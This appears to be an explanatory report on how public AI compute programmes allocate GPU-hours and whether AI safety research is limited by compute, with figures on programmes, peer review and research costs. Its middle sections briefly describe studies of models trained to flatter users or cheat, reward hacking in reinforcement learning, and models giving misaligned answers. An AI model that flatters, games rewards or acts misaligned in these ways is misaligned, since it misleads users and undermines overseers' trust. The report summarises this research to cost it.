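# Allocating public AI compute: priority for safety research and responsible access

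## What public compute programmes allocate, and how allocation steers research

Public AI compute programmes give researchers time on powerful computers that a government owns or rents. Researchers use this processing power, or compute, to train, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform in parallel the many simple calculations a neural network needs. A university group can usually afford only a few GPUs, but training a large model takes hundreds or thousands, all in one place with fast connections between them. Governments therefore buy large machines and share out the hours.

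Public compute programmes have fewer hours of computing time than researchers want. The British government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes an "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI. Programmes therefore have to choose among applicants, and their choices affect which AI research happens outside large companies. In particular, a programme can prioritise safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and it can reject projects that look dangerous.

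### GPU-hours, allocations, queues and quotas

Public programmes usually award compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. An allocation gives a named project a fixed number of GPU-hours for a fixed period, normally without money. Applicants to the main US programme need existing funds for salaries and all other costs, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the British programme also awards compute alone.

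Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the UK's most powerful public machine. It has 5,448 GPUs, so over the 8,760 hours in a year it can supply at most about 47.7 million GPU-hours. The true figure is lower, because operators take parts of the machine down for maintenance and some GPUs stand idle between jobs. In summer 2026 the *AI open access call* (2026) offered single projects up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 160 GPUs, or 3% of the machine, nonstop for a year. The whole call had an indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. That would cover five projects of the largest size, with 1 million hours left over, or 160 of the smallest, at 50,000 hours each.

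Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get access to the machine through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency. The last column below gives the number of GPUs a project could run continuously for the whole period.

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
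| Rapid Access | UK firms of small or medium size | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies and public bodies with projects in priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | From about 6 (smallest award over 12 months) to 320 (largest over 6) |

An allocation gives a project a budget of GPU hours rather than its own reserved GPUs. On Zenith, a newer machine at Cambridge, users request GPUs through a scheduling program called Slurm, according to the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. They state how many GPUs a job needs and for how long, and the job waits in a queue until that many are free. A project can therefore lose days to waiting even when it has plenty of hours left.

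Projects that save up their hours can delay everyone else's jobs. One that left all of its 1.4 million GPU-hours to the final month would need about 1,900 GPUs, a third of Isambard-AI. Open Access projects therefore have usage quotas, which spread consumption over the life of the award.

### One project from application to final report

Suppose a US university group wants to study how a language model internally represents false statements. It applies to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the federal programme that connects researchers with public and private computing. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps the group would go through.

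The group can begin with a start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months on a single machine and requires only an online form, with an optional page of text. Reviewers answer within two weeks. The group uses the allocation to measure how its code performs. If one experiment uses eight GPUs for 25 hours and the plan contains 60 experiments, the full request is 8 × 25 × 60 = 12,000 GPU-hours. Reviewers want to see this calculation. According to Dahan and colleagues, common reasons for failure include requesting an amount with no clear link to the planned computation and writing the proposal like a grant application.

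The main proposal is at most three pages long and covers the scientific goal, the resource estimate, the support the group needs and the team's experience. At least two reviewers read it, in rounds held about once a month. A matching committee, with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources, then assigns successful proposals to machines. It may cut the amount requested or move a project to a different machine. The group hears the result within three months and waits another one to three weeks for its accounts.

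An approved project has 12 months to use its hours. ACCESS, NSF's general allocation system, covers some of the same machines and requires the principal investigator (the project's lead researcher) to track what collaborators do and how much compute they use. The 2024 terms in the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* required only updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, then a three-page final report. Researchers must also make their results public, and NAIRR lists each award and its lead researcher on its website.

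### The main programmes in late 2026

**NAIRR.** The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, leads NAIRR with other federal agencies and private partners. It began as a pilot in January 2024. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that about 900 research teams and educators had received resources in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF announced that NAIRR would have a permanent operations center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, in partnership with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF pays the operations center $35 million over five years for a national web portal, user support, training and coordination. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the center from spending the money on buying or operating research hardware, and from running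 the competitions that select resources for NAIRR. An NSF office oversees the center and will review its performance after 24 months. Universities, agencies and companies still own the machines. Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, such as a university, a non-profit or a small business with a federal grant. Most machines are open to non-citizens.

Much of what NAIRR offers comes from companies as gifts in kind. NSF lists $20 million of credits on Microsoft's cloud and $30 million of support from Nvidia, $24 million of it as time on Nvidia's cloud service. Another contribution is one million GPU-hours, equal to about 114 GPUs for a year. Some donors also chose the research topic. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, while Anthropic offered ten researchers access to its Claude model for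 climate projects. These pledges date from the pilot phase and may not match what an applicant can get today. The January 2026 slides by Dahan and colleagues show the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". A programme that depends on gifts can lose capacity whenever a donor decides to pause or end its support. Donors also sit on the matching committee, though applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from donors.

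The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two government-funded clusters, Isambard-AI and Zenith. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* puts planned investment in them at over £350 million by 2030, as part of a commitment to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by the same year. Zenith replaced Dawn, an older Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, on the application page in October 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) put government spending on the upgrade at £36 million, for a sixfold increase in the Cambridge centre's power. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AIRR with UKRI, closed in July 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*, 2026). Staff of UKRI and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now make the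 final decisions on awards. Applicants must be in the UK, but they can come from universities, companies or public bodies.

The British government also rents computing capacity for firms. Under the *Cloud access call* (2026), it planned to give around 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credits with commercial cloud providers, up to £8 million in total. It also reserves some time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer for start-ups in which it has invested through its Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million fund. These start-ups can receive up to one million hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

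The **US Department of Energy** funds supercomputers at its national laboratories, including the leadership computing facilities at Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It built them mainly for simulation in physics, chemistry and engineering, but AI has taken a growing share of the work. The largest blocks of time have historically gone through INCITE, a yearly peer-reviewed competition open to researchers from any country. The department has kept another share for projects that serve its own mission, and the laboratories have awarded the rest at their discretion. Some restricted facilities admit only citizens. The newest machine, Lux at Oak Ridge, went live in November 2026. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls it the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The department also takes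 part in NAIRR, where it and the National Institutes of Health lead work on secure computing for sensitive data.

**EuroHPC AI Factories.** EuroHPC is a European Union body through which the Union and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers. Its AI Factories are centres that combine an AI supercomputer with staff who help start-ups, small firms and researchers use it. The Union and the host countries share the costs and divide the machine time accordingly. EuroHPC awards the Union's share through European calls, and national bodies award theirs under their own rules. EuroHPC chose the French state-owned manufacturer Bull to lead the €387m contract for LUMI-AI (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). That price is close to the whole British figure for Isambard-AI and Zenith up to 2030.

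### How the owner of the machine steers research

A public programme that gives away GPU time has to ration it by some rule other than the price a commercial cloud would charge, and whoever writes that rule influences what researchers work on.

The priorities of Britain's public compute calls changed quickly over the past year. The Innovator call, set out in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, closed in January 2026. It had a budget of 2 million GPU-hours and accepted almost any novel AI work. The summer's Open Access call had four times as many hours and favoured six areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety was not one of them. A safety group could still apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but reviewers scored applications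 partly on how well they fitted the priority areas. In the United States, one of NAIRR's published focus areas covers the same group's subject, since it includes methods that "improve AI interpretability, security and trust".

A list of priorities probably influences research less than it appears to, because applicants can redescribe work they had already planned. A reserved track, in which a programme awards a share of capacity separately from its open calls, is harder to get round. The Sovereign AI hours are one example, and the UK AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI, also has dedicated access.

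The owner can also influence research through the conditions it attaches to awards. NAIRR requires open publication, which may deter companies with trade secrets. UKRI makes firms share the cost. For industrial research by a small firm, the value of the compute may not exceed 70% of the project's eligible costs, so a firm that receives compute worth £70,000 must contribute at least £30,000 itself. For experimental development, which is closer to the market, the limit is 45%. In the Innovator call, applicants without an earlier AIRR award had to treat the first month as a trial. UKRI released their full allocation only after they had shown that their use was feasible and would scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours. UKRI designed this staged release to prevent waste, but a programme could also use it to withhold hours until a project had passed a safety check.

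Finally, UKRI and the department reserve the right to pause any Open Access project in favour of high-priority work or "urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. The clause exists to free up capacity, but it also makes an award a temporary permission to use the machine, which can be interrupted. This is important for a programme worried about misuse, because an application describes only what a team intends to do.

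### Public and private capacity

Allocation can steer only researchers who need public compute. Dahan and colleagues list five federally supported systems in NAIRR with Nvidia GPUs of the H100 generation, the type in Isambard-AI. These systems have 1,360 such GPUs in total, and NAIRR shares at least some of the systems with other programmes. Isambard-AI has four times as many, which brings the combined total to about 6,800. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, nearly fifteen times that total. It could use up the largest Open Access award in 14 hours. The Memphis GPU count is two years old and covers one company, so it understates private capacity in late 2026.

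The ratio depends on what one counts as public AI compute. NAIRR also offers about 2,100 older Nvidia GPUs, and Zenith and the European machines add more. Including the Energy Department's machines would change the total most, since Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has over 37,000 GPUs. But Frontier's GPUs are an older design, and scientific simulation takes up much of their time. A safety researcher could realistically apply for far fewer GPUs than governments hold.

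A programme's influence over an applicant depends on what the applicant could do without it. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a full Gateway award is worth $30,000 and the largest Open Access award $4.2 million. Failing to get a Gateway award would hardly affect an established company, but it might force a university group to drop its project. Few groups of any kind could replace the largest Open Access award. Public allocation can therefore strongly influence which safety questions academics and small organisations take up, but it can do very little to change what the largest AI companies train. Refusing a dangerous project keeps public resources out of it and may stop a team with no other source of compute, but a team with money can rent GPUs elsewhere.

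## Finding out whether safety research is short of compute

A programme that gives safety research priority is based on the assumption that more compute would produce more or better research. That is true only for projects that would run out of compute before any other resource. A group that lacks an engineer, or access to the internals of the model it wants to study, gains little from extra GPU-hours.

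Most researchers outside companies already have some GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Four GPUs running nonstop supply 96 GPU-hours a day, or about 2,900 a month. An ordinary university group can therefore run a study that needs a few hundred GPU-hours, but a study that needs 20,000 would occupy all four GPUs for about seven months.

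### What each kind of research uses

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, and much of their published work fits on a few GPUs. They often use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to break a model's internal activity into features, such as one that responds to legal language. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) used about 20 GPU-days, or 480 GPU-hours, including preliminary experiments. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025), researchers trained 90 sparse autoencoders in 114 hours on two GPUs, at most 228 GPU-hours. Larger models need more memory, though studying them doesn't always take long. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model with 70 billion parameters on two H200 GPUs.

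The compute required rises when researchers try to explain a whole model instead of a sample of its features. The method in *Circuit Insights* (2025) takes about 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, after 5 GPU-hours of preparation. One layer has about 16,000 features in that set-up, so a full layer would take about 130 GPU-hours, and large models have dozens of layers. Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote in 2024 that finding every feature in their Claude 3 Sonnet model would take much more compute than training it. This work also requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so outside researchers rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

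Evaluations test what a model does, and simple ones are cheap. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had cost less than $100. They assumed up to 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens (fragments of words), with answers of the same length. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, the resulting 400,000 tokens cost $24. Tests of AI agents on long tasks use far more tokens. An agent that attempts 200 tasks five times each, at 2 million tokens per attempt, uses 2 billion tokens, which cost $6,000 at an assumed $3 per million. To test a company's model, a researcher needs credits to use it rather than time on a public supercomputer.

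Some researchers deliberately train models to have flaws, such as flattery or cheating, to learn how the flaws arise and whether a remedy works. They normally adjust a small part of an open-weight model. Training one flawed model took 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used only about 20 training examples to produce models that flatter their users.

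Oversight researchers look for ways to check a model's work, often with a second model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) used two H100 GPUs to train a solver and an auditor, with a third for evaluation in some runs. New methods of alignment training can need similarly little compute. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used about 120 GPU-hours to train models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used 153 GPU-hours in total.

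In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards. Safety researchers worry about reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the intended task. The main experiments in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) used small simulated worlds and about 20 GPU-days (480 GPU-hours). Experiments on language models need more compute. *SimHack* (2026), which aimed to predict when reward hacking would begin, used about 9,000 GPU-hours for its benchmark of 325 training runs. The average run needed only 28 GPU-hours, so the total was high mainly because of the number of runs. Such work also needs good engineers to connect the separate programs that coordinate GPUs, generate answers and update the model.

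The safety projects that use the most compute concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 790 GPU-hours for one run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 6,300 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the safety group Geodesic Research tested whether training on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs changes how a model behaves. Each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, worth about $35,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered training text to build safeguards into open-weight models, used 128 H100s under a compute contract worth $476,000.

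The table compares these needs with a typical academic's four GPUs. GPU types differ in speed and memory, so the times are rough estimates.

| Work | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a company's model | Few or none | – | Credits, and sometimes internal access |
| Training one flawed model | About 1 | Under an hour | Open weights |
| Testing an alignment training method | 120 to 153 | 1 to 2 days | Open weights |
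| Sparse autoencoder study | 228 to 480 | 2 to 5 days | Open weights |
| Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model once | 6,300 | 2 months | Training text, engineers |
| 325 reinforcement learning runs | 9,000 | 3 months | Open weights, engineers |
| Pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model once | 20,000 | 7 months | Training text, engineers |

Published figures often leave out failed and exploratory runs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* mentions cancelled jobs, relaunches and extra experiments beyond the runs it lists. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 papers with their first authors' survey responses. The author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated in 46% of cases, and fewer in 15%. A programme that sets award sizes from published papers should add a margin.

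### How a shortage affects the results

A group short of compute can often still do its study, but with fewer repeats or a smaller model. Repeats matter because training the same model from a different random starting point, or seed, can give a different result. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used five seeds for each flawed model at sizes of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but one seed at 70 billion, citing compute constraints.

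Geodesic ran into the same limit even though it had time on the Isambard system in Bristol. It did not have enough compute to repeat its pretraining runs with different seeds. Chance variation between runs is a less serious problem for its main result, a drop in the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9% after adding text about well-behaved AIs, than for smaller findings, such as a fall of two to four percentage points in general ability. Geodesic also chose to train several weak models instead of fewer strong ones, so it tested them with two-option questions rather than long, realistic tasks.

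Public compute could fix the first problem with a fairly small allocation. Training one of Geodesic's models five times would take 100,000 GPU-hours, which is ten times a Gateway award but only 7% of the largest award in Britain's Open Access call.

More runs do not always add much. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on specially written documents stops a reward-hacking model from becoming misaligned in other ways. With only four or five runs per condition, the lowest p-value its statistical test could produce was 0.008 (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance). The main comparisons reached that minimum, so there were enough runs to detect a large effect. Before funding dozens of repeats, a programme should ask what size of effect the applicant needs to detect.

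Better engineering can also let a group do more with the compute it already has. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of standard efficiency methods. For a group that hasn't made these changes, a few days of an engineer's time would help more than doubling its allocation.

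### What surveys and publication records show

Most AI researchers do not describe compute as their main constraint. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed US researchers in 2022, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full survey design. The team listed about 27,000 authors from leading AI journals and conferences and 3,900 people in industry, and received 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics.

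Of these respondents, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, against 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. This fits the safety papers, where compute shortages more often changed a study's size than visibly prevented it.

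CSET also found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough. It warned that providing large amounts of public compute could widen existing inequalities, because these users would be best placed to claim it. Usage records give some support to that concern. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and for about three-quarters of the computing time.

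The survey is weaker evidence about safety research in 2026. It covered all of AI and took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fewer than 2% of the people on the original list completed it. It may also have missed shortages that researchers had already worked around. One respondent was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Participants at a 2024 NSF workshop described the same behaviour among academics. Researchers steer their agendas towards what they can do with the machines they have, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024).

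Studies of the gap between universities and companies suggest a more serious shortage. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models. Among the quarter that used the most compute, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. The gap has not closed since. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

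These findings don't necessarily contradict Gelles and colleagues, who saw no meaningful difference between the GPU-hours that academics and industry researchers had used on their largest projects. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at hardware in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that teams with industry authors used equipment five times as powerful. Groups can report equal GPU-hours and still have very unequal compute, because an hour on a cheap desktop GPU counts the same as an hour on the newest data-centre GPU.

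The gap in building large models also matters less for research that starts from a finished model. Universities can study open-weight models that companies paid to train, and most of the cheap projects in the table use them. Besiroglu and colleagues still recommend that public programmes favour interpretability, safety and security, on the grounds that companies may do too little of this work.

Publication records show that researchers can do influential work with few GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, used a median of four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their GPUs, the best-equipped fifth had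 84% to 90% of the computing capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. But neither study can count the experiments that researchers never ran, and citations are a poor measure of whether a paper makes AI safer.

In Prolific's survey report, *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, 15% of respondents named compute and other resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, behind human feedback (30%), evaluation problems (24%) and gaps in theory (22%). Prolific sells human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in the top answer.

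Staff may have become a tighter limit since these surveys. Allen and Taufer report that new NSF grants fell by about 20% in the 2025 financial year, and the success rate for applications dropped from 26% to 19%. NAIRR and AIRR awards do not pay salaries, so a group that loses its grant may have nobody to use the computing hours. Gil and Jha add that graduate students often run their groups' computers themselves, repairing machines and updating software when they could be doing research.

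The evidence suggests that most safety groups run short of people, data or ideas before they run short of GPUs. The main exceptions are groups that pretrain models or need hundreds of training runs. Part of a general subsidy would therefore go to groups whose work it would barely change. A few large awards to the groups that do lack compute could make new studies possible.

### Offering access to models as well as GPUs

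A researcher may have plenty of GPUs and still be unable to study the most capable models, because companies keep the weights private. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists providing compute and providing outside access to models as separate problems. In 2022, Heim and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed that NAIRR should supply both.

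Under their proposal, NAIRR would run a platform that lets researchers use large models without downloading them, by sending requests through an application programming interface (API). Some models would run on NAIRR's machines and others on their developers' own, and researchers could spend their NAIRR compute budget on either. The platform would also let researchers adjust models and study their internals, which ordinary commercial APIs seldom allow. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply separately for those with high potential for misuse. NAIRR would watch for suspicious activity and could restrict what users asked a model or how they changed it.

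This arrangement could save public money, since training a large model costs millions of dollars and studying a finished one can cost very little. It would also spare academics the work of installing a model that needs many connected GPUs. Heim and Anderljung expected that persuading companies to take part would be the hardest step. They suggested paying developers, protecting their models with strong security and appealing to their interest in public trust. They also proposed starting with models built by academics, to prove the platform worked. Even then, a company could refuse to expose the internals of its best model to protect its trade secrets.

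Researchers can study open-weight models without that negotiation, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already offers supervised access to them. Northeastern University leads the project, with about $9 million from NSF. A researcher uses the NNsight library to write a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change while the model runs. NDIF runs the program on a shared server that already has the model loaded, then sends back the requested values. Many users can share one copy of the model, so nobody has to reserve a set of GPUs for a few minutes of work.

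NDIF is most useful for models that a university group cannot load. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, slightly more than ten H100s can hold. A group with four GPUs could not run it at that precision however long it waited, but could experiment on it through NDIF. The service suits short experiments on finished models. It cannot replace an allocation for pretraining, and it does not give access to closed models.

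Researchers who only need to query a closed model can use the company's commercial API if someone pays for it. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes initiatives by NSF and the Energy Department to let researchers get such access directly through their grants. API access is enough for many evaluations, but not for interpretability, which requires access to the model's internals.

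### Compute grants from companies and charities

Safety researchers can get free compute from companies as well as public programmes. Companies usually give credits or time on their own products. OpenAI's NAIRR credits, for example, help researchers evaluate its models but do not give them the weights. OpenAI is also paying for tests of its own products, and could stop if it disliked the results.

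Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers TPUs, its own AI chips, for free. In a discussion under the forum post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, one user of the scheme complained that it did not cover related cloud services such as storage. According to this user, many people gave up chip time worth over $50,000 a month because they could not afford these other services, which cost less than $500 a month. This is one person's account and several years old, but a public programme could easily make the same mistake by awarding GPU-hours without storage or support.

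Non-profits can reserve their machines for safety work and decide quickly. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, runs a cluster for this purpose. According to an online wiki, *Safety Research & Resources*, the cluster supported 77 safety papers in 2024, though the wiki does not show how many of those projects would have gone ahead anyway. The forum post proposed a shared cluster for academic and independent alignment researchers, because small groups were spending many hours managing their own servers. Its author did not know how much demand there was and asked researchers to fill in a survey. EleutherAI, an open research group, replied to the post with an offer of compute "with minimal bureaucracy".

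Private grants suit small or urgent projects, and researchers without a university post may have no other option. Public machines are better for pretraining and other projects that need tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Some groups use both: Geodesic thanked Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for the compute behind *Alignment Pretraining*. Applicants should therefore list the private compute they already have or have applied for, so that reviewers can see what a public award would add.

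### A test for the binding limit

A programme can put five questions to a safety applicant, whatever definition of safety research it adopts. The answers should fit on one page.

1. **How long would the work take on the group's own machines?** The applicant divides the GPU-hours in the plan by the number it can use each month. If the answer is under three months, the length of a Gateway award, compute is probably not the binding limit.
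2. **Does the group have the model and data it needs?** If the study depends on the internals of a closed model, the applicant should show that the developer has agreed to give access.
3. **Who will run the jobs?** The applicant names a person with the skills and a salary for the whole period. That person also needs clearance from their institution before the award starts to run.
4. **What would the extra hours change?** A good answer names a result that is now uncertain and explains how more seeds or a larger model would settle it.
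5. **What would the group buy with the same value in cash?** At $3 per GPU-hour, 20,000 hours are worth $60,000. A group that would spend the money on an engineer probably needs one more than it needs GPUs. This answer should carry less weight than the others, since researchers tend to prefer cash because they can spend it on anything.

Suppose a group with four GPUs asks for 100,000 GPU-hours to pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model with five seeds. The work would take almost three years on its own machines. If the group already has the training text and an engineer who has run such jobs before, compute is clearly what limits the project. The same group might also ask for 480 GPU-hours to train sparse autoencoders. Its own GPUs could do that in five days, so an award would save little time. An independent researcher with no GPUs could make the same request and qualify as short of compute.

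A good project can still fail the test. A group without an engineer could receive a few weeks of staff support and a small trial allocation, then apply again once its code runs. A group that needs to look inside a model too large for its own machines would find access to a hosted copy more useful than GPU-hours. If most safety applicants fail on the second or third question, the programme should spend any additional money on model access or engineers before it reserves more compute for safety research.

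## Judging applications by peer review

Even after a programme turns away projects that don't depend on compute, the remaining applicants usually request more computing time than it has. Most programmes choose among them by peer review, in which other researchers judge each application's scientific merit, technical readiness or both. The United States has two long-running versions, one for thousands of projects of every size and one for a few dozen very large projects. In Britain's newer version, applicants review each other.

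### From the NSF centres to ACCESS

NSF has allocated supercomputer time by merit review since it opened its national centres in the mid-1980s, according to the XSEDE reviewer manual (2019). XSEDE ran the system from 2011 to 2022. It succeeded TeraGrid, a network that linked machines at several centres in the 2000s, and ACCESS replaced it in September 2022. The machines changed every few years, but some of the rules in the 2019 manual were almost three decades old.

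Under XSEDE, a committee of about 40 volunteer experts met four times a year. Each request went to two to four reviewers, with more for larger requests, and staff tried to give each reviewer no more than ten requests per meeting. Reviewers rated each request from "Excellent" to "Reject". At the meeting, the reviewers of each request spent five to ten minutes settling their disagreements. The full committee then discussed the largest requests and split into groups by field for the rest. Two computing specialists judged each of the smallest requests without a meeting. Committee members did not attend any meeting where their own large requests were up for discussion.

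Reviewers considered whether the method suited the question, the planned experiments were necessary and sufficient, and the project would use the machine efficiently. They did not judge the science again if a national agency or foundation had already reviewed and funded it. They could reject a request that lacked performance data or did not explain why the team's other computers were not enough.

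ACCESS kept these criteria and added a fourth on the grant that funds the project. Reviewers check whether the request fits the grant's aims and whether the grant pays for enough people to do the work. ACCESS made a bigger change to how much effort it requires of small users. Its *Project Types* sets out four tiers, with more paperwork for larger requests.

| Tier | Limit in ACCESS Credits | Proposal | Review | When to apply |
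|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Abstract | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Discover | 1.5 million | 1 page | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Up to 3 pages | Merit review by committee members | Any time |
| Maximize | None (awarded as time on named machines) | Up to 10 pages | Merit review by the full committee | Every 6 months |

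A credit is worth roughly one hour on a single processor core, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. A GPU-hour takes more credits, at a rate that each machine's operator sets. Projects in the first three tiers get half their credits at the start and the other half after a progress report. The operator must also agree before a project can exchange credits for time on its machine, so even an Explore project must pass two checks.

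The lighter process is fast. ACCESS (2026) reported in slides from January 2026 that it approved most requests in under 24 hours. The process has also attracted people who never use their credits. ACCESS's *EC+ Quarterly Meeting Notes* describe a growing gap between the number of open projects and actual usage, with more projects at zero. One manager thought usage had probably been better under XSEDE, because people who had worked hard for an allocation knew what to do with it. He thought just getting new users to log in would solve 80% of the problem. Unused credits do little harm as long as nobody else is waiting for them, and holding back the second half limits how many can go unused.

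In 2026, it was still unclear what would follow ACCESS. The February agenda for ACCESS's *RP Forum Meeting* (2026) included the questions of whether operators had the guidance they needed to prepare for April 2027 and what would happen if the project ended without a successor. By July, ACCESS teams were drafting plans for a sixth year, according to ACCESS's minutes, *2026-07-21* (2026).

### Cutting awards when requests exceed supply

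NSF's system assesses what each project deserves separately from what the machines can supply. XSEDE's reviewers did not learn the total demand for each machine until they finished their individual reviews. The committee recommended an amount for each project on merit alone, and XSEDE reported the total to NSF as a measure of real need. Staff made any cuts afterwards. ACCESS does the same for its Maximize tier. If the recommended amounts far exceed the supply, staff apply a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants.

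Suppose the committee recommends 1 million, 200,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours for three projects, but only 1 million GPU-hours are available. An equal cut would take 20% from each. A graduated formula might take nothing from the smallest project, 10% from the middle one and 23% from the largest, leaving the largest with 770,000.

Such formulas spare small users but work badly for some projects. A simulation team can often run fewer cases and still publish. But a safety group that requested 100,000 GPU-hours to pretrain a model five times, and received 23% less, could complete only three runs, with 17,000 hours left over. A programme that expects such requests should ask applicants to state the smallest award with which they could still answer their research question.

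Canada's national programme also takes review scores into account, scaling requests for ordinary processors by the application's score and size. The share of this demand that it could meet fell from 89% in 2013 to 40% in 2019, 2020 and 2021, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2022 resource allocations competition results*. New machines helped raise the share to 84% in the 2025 competition, but the programme met only 31% of the demand for GPUs (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). A programme for AI research should therefore expect much deeper cuts than the overall figures for a national system suggest.

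ACCESS had less need to cut requests when it last published detailed figures. In the Maximize round that closed in September 2024, it awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours and nearly 1.6 billion hours on ordinary processors to 90 projects, according to ACCESS's *Announcements*. The average project received 90% of its request, and there was room for more awards. These figures are two years old and combine GPUs with ordinary processors, so they may not show a shortage of the newest GPUs.

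### INCITE's few, very large awards

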